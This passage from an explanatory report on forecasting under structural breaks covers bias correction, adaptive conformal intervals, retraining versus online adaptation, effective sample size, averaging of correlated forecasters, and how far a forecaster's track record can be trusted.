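If the bias grows steadily, the correction lags behind it. With a weight of 0.3, the remaining bias settles at 3.3 times the growth per period, so a growing bias becomes a constant one. The lag is larger at longer horizons. A forecaster working twelve months ahead can only use errors from at least twelve months before the month it is forecasting, so with the same weight the remaining bias is 14.3 times the monthly growth.

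Some newer methods learn how strongly to correct a forecast. *COSA*, published in 2026, keeps a pretrained forecaster frozen and trains a small linear layer during use. That layer computes a correction from the original forecast and some statistics of recent outcomes, and a learned gate scales the correction.

### Widening the intervals instead

A forecaster may also give a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Conformal prediction builds such ranges around any model's forecasts. In its simplest form, it finds the size that 90% of recent errors stayed within and extends the range by that amount on either side of the forecast. If future errors resemble past ones, the range will contain about 90% of outcomes, but after a break it may contain far fewer.

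Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add one adjustable number, a, which starts at the target miss rate of 0.1. After each outcome it changes by the rule

new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The next range must cover a share 1 − a of past errors. Gibbs and Candès set γ, the step size, to 0.005.

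Suppose a temperature forecast is 20 °C and, with the last 100 errors ranked from smallest to largest, the 90th is 3.0 °C and the 91st is 3.2 °C. Let a be the share of past errors the range may leave out, starting at 0.1. The range then covers 90 of the 100 errors and runs from 17 to 23 °C. If the temperature reaches 24 °C, a drops to 0.0955. The next range must cover 90.45% of past errors, so it uses the 91st error and extends 3.2 °C either way. If the temperature had stayed within the range, a would have risen only to 0.1005. One miss therefore lowers a by as much as nine hits raise it, which keeps the miss rate near one in ten.

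The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data behave. After T periods, the share of misses differs from 0.1 by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (γT)

The proof first shows that a stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If a falls below zero, the method issues an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, so a rises again. If a exceeds 1, the range is empty and always misses, so a falls. Since each excess miss lowers a by a fixed amount, these bounds limit the number of excess misses.

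The guarantee is useful only over long periods, though. With γ = 0.005 the limit is 181/T, so it is uninformative for the first 181 periods. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target would take about 18,000 periods, or fifty years of daily forecasts. A step size of 0.05 shortens this to 1,900 periods but makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide. These figures are worst cases, and the method usually does much better.

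The guarantee also covers only the average over time, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the standard one. A method that issued an infinitely wide range on nine days and an empty one on the tenth would meet the guarantee exactly. Ranges that are too wide in calm years can offset ranges that are too narrow in a crisis. Twenty-three misses in a row would make the range infinite.

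Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve shares. They chose four as their main examples because the ordinary method clearly failed on them, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. For all four, the adaptive ranges' hit rate, averaged over two years at a time, stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow, though a two-year average can hide a bad month. They report that the method also did well on the other eight.

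Widening a range also doesn't remove a bias. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.24. Around an unbiased forecast, a 90% range extends about 0.39 either way. If the forecast is too low by 1, the range must extend about 1.31 either way to contain the same share of outcomes, and nearly all of them fall in its upper half. Correcting the centre first gives a much narrower and more useful range.

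### Retraining, adapting or retrieving

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what to do about it. Zhu's textbook chapter *Governing Forecasts Over Time* distinguishes between maintaining a forecast, refitting the same model to newer data, and rethinking the model itself. Zhu gives the example of the American mortgage market, where many institutions updated their estimates of default rates in early 2007 but kept assuming that losses in different places would not happen together, an assumption that failed in 2008.

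Refitting on a schedule makes sense when drift is gradual. Suppose the bias grows by g each period, retraining removes it, and each retraining costs K in the same units as squared error. Retraining every n periods then costs about g²n²/3 + K/n per period, which is lowest when

n³ = 3K / (2g²)

The best retraining interval halves if retraining costs one-eighth as much, and shrinks by only 37% if drift becomes twice as fast. This helps explain why the best interval in the retail tests mentioned earlier ranged from two to ten weeks, depending on the data and the kind of forecast.

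Scheduled retraining is little use against a sudden break, and retraining immediately after one may not help much either. A model that gives every observation equal weight will barely change, because most of its data predate the break, while dropping the old data leaves too few observations to learn from.

Retraining can also make a forecaster worse. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses useful abilities while learning from new data, especially when those data are scarce or noisy. They recommend full retraining only when conditions have changed greatly and new data are plentiful. They also report a case in which retraining with a new objective improved the central forecasts but could make the forecast ranges worse, so checking only one kind of accuracy is not enough.

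*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) presents ELF, a method that adjusts a large pretrained model's forecasts without changing the model itself. ELF trains a small linear model on the series as outcomes arrive and combines the two models' forecasts. It updates the linear model and how it combines the forecasts every 200 time steps, which is about eight days of hourly data.

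Each model's share of the mixture depends on its past errors:

weight ∝ e^(−0.5 × total past error)

Error here means average error relative to that of a simple seasonal forecast. If the pretrained model's error averages 1.2 per update and the linear model's averages 1.0, their totals differ by 1 after five updates, and the pretrained model gets a weight of 38%. After fifty such updates, its weight is below 1%. If it then became the better model by the same margin, it would need another fifty updates to return to 50%. ELF therefore calculates two sets of weights, one from the whole history and one from the latest five updates, and uses the same rule to decide how much weight to give each set.

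Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five pretrained models, including Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, on nine standard datasets of weather, traffic and electricity. ELF reduced the error in every comparison, by 0.1% to 52%. For one model, the average reduction was more than 10%.

An update took 0.38 seconds on two ordinary processors. Retraining one of the smaller pretrained models at every update took more than 15 minutes and gave less accurate forecasts. Retraining it once, after the first 2,000 time steps, and then freezing it again made it 4% to 20% worse than leaving it unchanged. Lee and colleagues suggest that the single retraining helped in the short term but damaged the model's ability to handle later changes. Two thousand hours is under three months, so the model may also have learned one season's patterns and applied them all year.

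These results don't directly measure recovery from a break. The pretrained model's weight tended to decline over time, which suggests that much of the gain came from learning lasting features of each series. ELF's linear model also treats old and new data equally, so it would adapt slowly after a change in relationships. The weights on the models could adapt faster, but would still take several weeks with hourly data.

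Retrieval works differently because it changes the model's input. A language model with search can use a news report within minutes, before any outcome shows that its old forecast was wrong, as GPT-5 did for its inflation estimates in April 2026. Pretrained time-series models can also retrieve similar episodes from a database and add them to their input. Xie and colleagues point out that irrelevant or noisy examples make forecasts worse, and after a new kind of break there may be no similar episode to find. The table compares the three approaches.

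| | Retraining | Online adaptation | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High each time | Very low per update | Some extra time for every forecast |
| Earliest response | After enough new outcomes for a training run | After the next few outcomes | When relevant information appears |
| Main danger | Forgetting, or learning a temporary pattern | Following noise, or waiting for late outcomes | Irrelevant or misleading material |
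| What stays out of date | Whatever changes after the new cutoff | The frozen model's own parameters | The model's assumptions about what is normal |

Operators can combine these approaches, but they need to update the forecast ranges as well as the model. Xie and colleagues note that online adaptation changes a model's errors, so ranges based on errors from before the adaptation may no longer contain the intended share of outcomes. The adaptive conformal rule is one way to update the ranges.

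### When a correction makes forecasts worse

Correcting for recent errors assumes that they will continue. If a shock fades, the forecaster keeps correcting for an error that is no longer there. Suppose sales jump for a while and then return to normal, while the underlying model forecasts the normal level throughout. The table shows the total squared error of one-day-ahead forecasts, ignoring noise, divided by the square of the jump's size.

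| The shock lasts | No correction | Weight 0.3 | Full latest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1.18 | 2 |
| 2 days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 days | 7 | 3.6 | 2 |

A correction makes one-day-ahead forecasts worse if a shock lasts one day and better if it lasts more than two. The break-even point is two days whatever the weight of the correction, and noise pushes it slightly later.

A correction that works well for tomorrow's demand can be harmful for next year's budget, partly because errors in long-range forecasts take longer to become known. When year-ahead forecasts are issued monthly, the latest known error belongs to a forecast made a year ago. If a forecaster adds that full error to each new forecast, a six-month shock causes six months of errors and then, a year after it began, six months of equal errors in the opposite direction. This correction helps only if the shock lasts more than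 two years.

A recording error does even more damage, because it enters the forecast twice. Suppose the true value stays at 100, but the shifted-average model, with m = 100 and r = 0.8, receives a reading of 80. Its next forecast is 84, which is 16 too low. An intercept correction adds the latest error of −20, lowering the forecast to 64. After a correct reading the next day, the correction raises the forecast to 116. Without the correction, the errors would have been 16 and 0 instead of 36 and −16.

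Hendry concludes that a genuine shift and a faulty reading need corrections of opposite sign, so no automatic rule can be right for both. He thinks this may explain why intercept corrections and differencing have often performed badly.

One compromise is to correct only after an alarm. In the worked series, CUSUM dated the change to date 7, and the errors on dates 7 and 8 average 1.1. Adding 1.1 to the forecasts from date 9 onwards gives a mean squared error of 0.07 on the last four dates, compared with 0.12 for the exponentially weighted correction. This method also leaves the forecasts unchanged while the errors are stable, and a single error of 1.3 would not trigger a correction. But this series suits the method, because its average jumps once and stays there. If the bias grew steadily, a fixed correction would soon be too small, and the exponentially weighted one would work better.

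An operator who corrects forecasts continuously should still run the alarm on the uncorrected errors. Suppose a model's bias grows by 0.1 every period and there is no noise. With the CUSUM settings used here, an alarm on the uncorrected errors goes off in the eighth period. An alarm on the errors left after a 0.3-weight correction goes off in the 25th, when the model's uncorrected bias has reached 2.5.

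## How far can a track record be trusted if errors are not stationary?

Anyone who trusts a forecaster because of its past results assumes that the next questions will resemble the old ones. If the forecaster's errors are stationary, this is reasonable, and its average score over a long record approaches its expected future score. After a regime change, the old average still describes the old period correctly, but it may be a poor estimate of future scores.

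*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) shows how to compare two forecasters without assuming stationarity. Its method, one of the newer tests for bounded scores mentioned earlier, puts a 95% range around the average difference between their scores so far, and the range stays valid however the world changes. The paper compares the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the range showed that the odds had been more accurate on average. This conclusion is firm for those ten seasons, but applying it to 2020 requires assuming that the new season would be like the old ones, which no statistical method can guarantee.

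### How much information is in 100 errors?

Persistent errors make a record less informative even if they are stationary. The average of n independent errors with a standard deviation of s has a variance of s²/n. Now suppose that each error has a correlation of r with the next one, r² with the one after that, and so on. The variance of the average is then approximately

(s²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …)

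The sum r + r² + r³ + … equals r/(1 − r), so the bracket equals (1 + r)/(1 − r). This is the variance that a smaller number of independent errors would give, and that number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With an autocorrelation of 0.8, 100 errors contain about as much information about the average bias as 11 independent errors. The 100 errors in the table have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.

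| Autocorrelation | Effective sample size | 95% confidence interval for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 11 | −0.29 to 0.89 |

An analyst who ignored the errors' autocorrelation of 0.8 would report a clear bias, but the data are also consistent with no bias, or with a bias three times as large as the one reported. It would take 900 errors with this autocorrelation to estimate the bias as precisely as 100 independent errors would. The formula is rough for short records. Such records also tend to understate the autocorrelation, so the real interval around the estimated bias is often wider still.

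At an autocorrelation of 1, the formula gives an effective sample size of zero. The errors then follow a random walk, and their average becomes less certain as the record grows. If each step has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n errors has a standard deviation of about √(n/3), which is 5.8 for 100 errors and 58 for 10,000. Correcting the next forecast by the average of the last 100 errors would typically leave an error of 5.8, compared with 1 if only the latest error were used.

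### When one event decides the record

When questions share a cause, the effective sample is also smaller, and a forecaster can get the best record by gambling. Suppose an evenly balanced election decides the answers to 40 questions. An honest forecaster gives each a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that one side will win scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, for an average of 0.5, but still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If ten gamblers pick sides independently, at least one of them will be right 99.9% of the time, so a user who chooses the forecaster with the best record will almost always choose a gambler, whose expected score on the next election is still 0.5.

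*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this a winner's curse. It cites the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, but a model that is overconfident in the right direction by chance would benefit in the same way. The paper recommends testing on several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that any one election affects only one period. If each election were a toss-up, a forecaster who guessed the winners would be right three times in a row only one time in eight.

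### Choosing between two forecasters

Suppose forecaster A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.01 in calm periods and worse by 0.05 after breaks. If the aftermath of breaks takes up a share p of the time, A is the better choice when

0.01 × (1 − p) > 0.05 × p

which means p below 0.01/0.06, or one sixth. In general, the break-even share is the calm advantage divided by the sum of the calm advantage and the loss after breaks.

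Over a ten-year record, A is ahead by 0.004 on average if one year falls in the aftermath of a break, but behind by 0.002 if two do. The ranking therefore depends on how often breaks happen and how long their effects last, which are hard to estimate. With breaks about 15% of the time, Hendry's figure for British GDP, A would be almost level.

A record from calm years alone cannot show whether A is the better choice. More questions from those years make the estimate of A's 0.01 advantage more precise but give no information about the loss after breaks. If one year in six were a break year and the years were independent, five calm years in a row would still happen 40% of the time. Ruling out such a rate at the usual 5% level would take 17 calm years in a row. Even then, the user would not know how badly A does after a break. If the loss after breaks were 0.2 instead of 0.05, A would be the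 better choice only if breaks filled less than about 5% of the time.

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, treats a forecaster's gains over a simple benchmark like the returns on an investment. One of the measures borrowed from finance is the Sortino ratio, the average gain divided by the typical size of the losses:

Sortino ratio = average gain / √(average of squared losses, counting gains as zero)

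In forecasts of American GDP growth one quarter ahead, from 2007 to 2019, a neural network improved on the benchmark by more than the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. But the professionals had a higher Sortino ratio, 1.80 compared with 1.09, because they rarely did much worse than the benchmark. Kernel ridge regression, another machine learning method, had a ratio of 2.85.

The ratio is a better guide than average accuracy for users who cannot tolerate a bad year but, like average accuracy, it is useful to them only if the record already contains some bad periods. If the record covered only calm years and forecaster A beat B in all of them, A would have no losses to count and its ratio would be infinite.

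### What averaging several forecasters removes

A user who can't tell which record to trust may prefer to average several forecasters. This removes only the errors that they do not share. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) splits the tendency of each language model to make errors into two parts:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

U is a component common to all the models, ξ is the model's own, and ρ is the correlation between any two models. The same split works for forecast errors. Averaging N forecasters leaves the common part as it was and divides the variance of the separate parts by N. If each forecaster's errors have a variance of s², then

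variance of the average forecast's error = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The table gives the typical error of the average forecast as a share of one forecaster's typical error.

| Forecasters averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 86% | 93% |
| 10 | 32% | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 78% | 90% |

Forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States fit this formula well. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that predicted weekly cases. The official forecast combined 28 models, and the median model's error was 0.87 times that of a forecast that repeated the latest figure. The formula gives 0.68 for the combined forecast, close to the actual 0.66. Independent errors would have given about 0.16. The match is partly luck, because the correlation comes from forecasts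 of cases and the accuracy figures from forecasts of deaths. The combination beat the best single model by only 1%, but nobody knew beforehand which model would be best.

Averaging repeated forecasts from the same language model improves accuracy only slightly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with search improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Ten runs remove nine tenths of the error due to random variation between runs, so even an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the score only to about 0.141.

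Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, though some of this is unavoidable because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used estimation questions, so a shared yes/no outcome cannot explain its results. In three of its four tests, averaging 14 or 15 models reduced the bias by a factor of at most 1.04, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost 4.

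It is not clear how to find models with different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so a team of the top models on a leaderboard may be less varied than a random one. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team directly. They rely on an exact rule for squared error:

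team's error = average member's error − average squared distance of members from the team's forecast

If three models give 60%, 70% and 80% to an event that happens, their average Brier score is 0.0967. Their combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.0067 better because the models disagree. Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included four of the models. Dropping Grok 4 would have lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, although Grok ranked third on its own. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would have lowered it by less than 0.1. The gains are probably overstated because the researchers chose the best team and measured its score on the same questions. They also gave no confidence intervals.

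Averaging forecasts is least useful after a break. Suppose that in calm times ten forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of 0.2 with one another. Averaging the forecasts then cuts the expected squared error by 72%, from s² to 0.28s². If a break gives all ten a bias of 2s because they learned the same old normal level, the expected squared error is 5s² for one forecaster and 4.28s² for the average, a cut of only 14%. The ten forecasts would still agree closely, which could make a user more confident in them.

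### Three views on trust

Old findings about drift are less relevant to systems that are updated often and use live data, but they still matter. A test of GPT-4 is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, and models with search can follow news that came after their training. But updating did not prevent the failures of 2021. Goulet Coulombe's models were refitted every two years, yet all but one forecast American inflation from 2021 to mid-2024 no better than a simple benchmark that used only past inflation. Stevanović's models, refitted every month, also kept predicting a quick return to normal.

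Updating also shortens the record. If a developer replaces a system every six months, its year-ahead forecasts will never come due while it is in use. With one outcome a month, the system collects six periods of data before it is replaced, a third of the 18 that the mean-zero test needs to detect even a moderate bias. The user is then trusting the developer's way of updating, whose record covers a series of different systems. That record can be long, but only if the developer documents what changed. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the software around the model, such as its prompts and tools, so readers could not tell exactly which system had produced the scores.

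A second view is that no past record is evidence about a new regime. Taken strictly, this means giving every forecaster equal weight. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested whether weighting forecasters by their past accuracy worked better. Some forecasters went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks. Weighting made the combined forecasts of cases worse than the equally weighted median, but it improved the forecasts of deaths, for which some forecasters had been reliably good. Past records therefore carried some information during the pandemic, but not for every quantity.

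Past breaks are evidence too, though there are usually very few of them. If a forecaster has come through three breaks without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After ten breaks without a failure, the limit falls to 26%. The Hemisphere Neural Network was the only model that stayed ahead of Goulet Coulombe's benchmark after 2021, and it had also done well on inflation before the pandemic. That is encouraging, but Goulet Coulombe designed the model, and the later period covers only 14 quarters. If the autocorrelation of its gains were 0.5, those quarters would provide less evidence than five independent ones.

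The third view is that trust should be judged separately by domain, forecast horizon and time since the last update. Much of the evidence supports this. AI weather models keep their accuracy for two-day forecasts while slower biases build up, and inflation models were furthest off at long horizons. How hard a period is to predict also matters. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, several models had almost the same average error on one dataset, but on one of its series a neural network did better in difficult stretches and a simple linear model was often better in easy ones. However, the paper's measure of difficulty uses the outcomes, so a user cannot calculate it before choosing a forecaster.

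Estimating how reliable a forecaster is under particular conditions takes a lot of data. Suppose a record has 600 independent questions whose Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall average has a standard error of 0.008. Dividing the record into six topics, three horizons and three ages leaves about 11 questions per group and raises the standard error to 0.06, which is larger than most differences between good forecasters.

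A sensible compromise is to move each group's average part of the way towards the overall average. The weight on the group's own average is

n / (n + v/τ²)

where n is the number of questions in the group, v is the variance of scores within a group and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups. If τ is 0.03, a group of 11 questions gets a weight of about 0.2. A forecaster that scores 0.15 overall and 0.25 on year-ahead economic questions should then expect about 0.17 on the next ones.

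Of the three views, this one fits the evidence best, but it cannot make up for missing data. If the record contains no breaks, dividing it into smaller groups cannot show how the system performs after a break, and the second view is right about that period. Until outcomes from the new regime arrive, the user has to rely on alarms and corrections, wider forecast ranges, and decisions that do not depend on the forecast being right.

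### Questions to ask about a forecaster's record

- Did the system on offer earn this record, or did an earlier version with a different model, prompt or search tool?
- Did the forecaster issue every forecast before the outcome was available, and did the scorers compare it with rivals that had the same information?
- How many separate periods does the record cover, and how strongly do the errors in one period resemble those in the next?
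- Does the record include a break? If so, how large did the errors become, and how long did they take to shrink?
- How accurate were the forecasts on this topic and at this horizon, and how many questions is that figure based on?
- Were the errors mostly in one direction, and has their average changed since the last update?
- How many other forecasters were in the running when this one came out on top, and has it done well in a second period since?
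- Do the other forecasts that seem to confirm this one come from models with similar training data, or from people who use those models?
- How soon after a failure would the outcomes reveal it, and what would a wrong forecast cost in the meantime?
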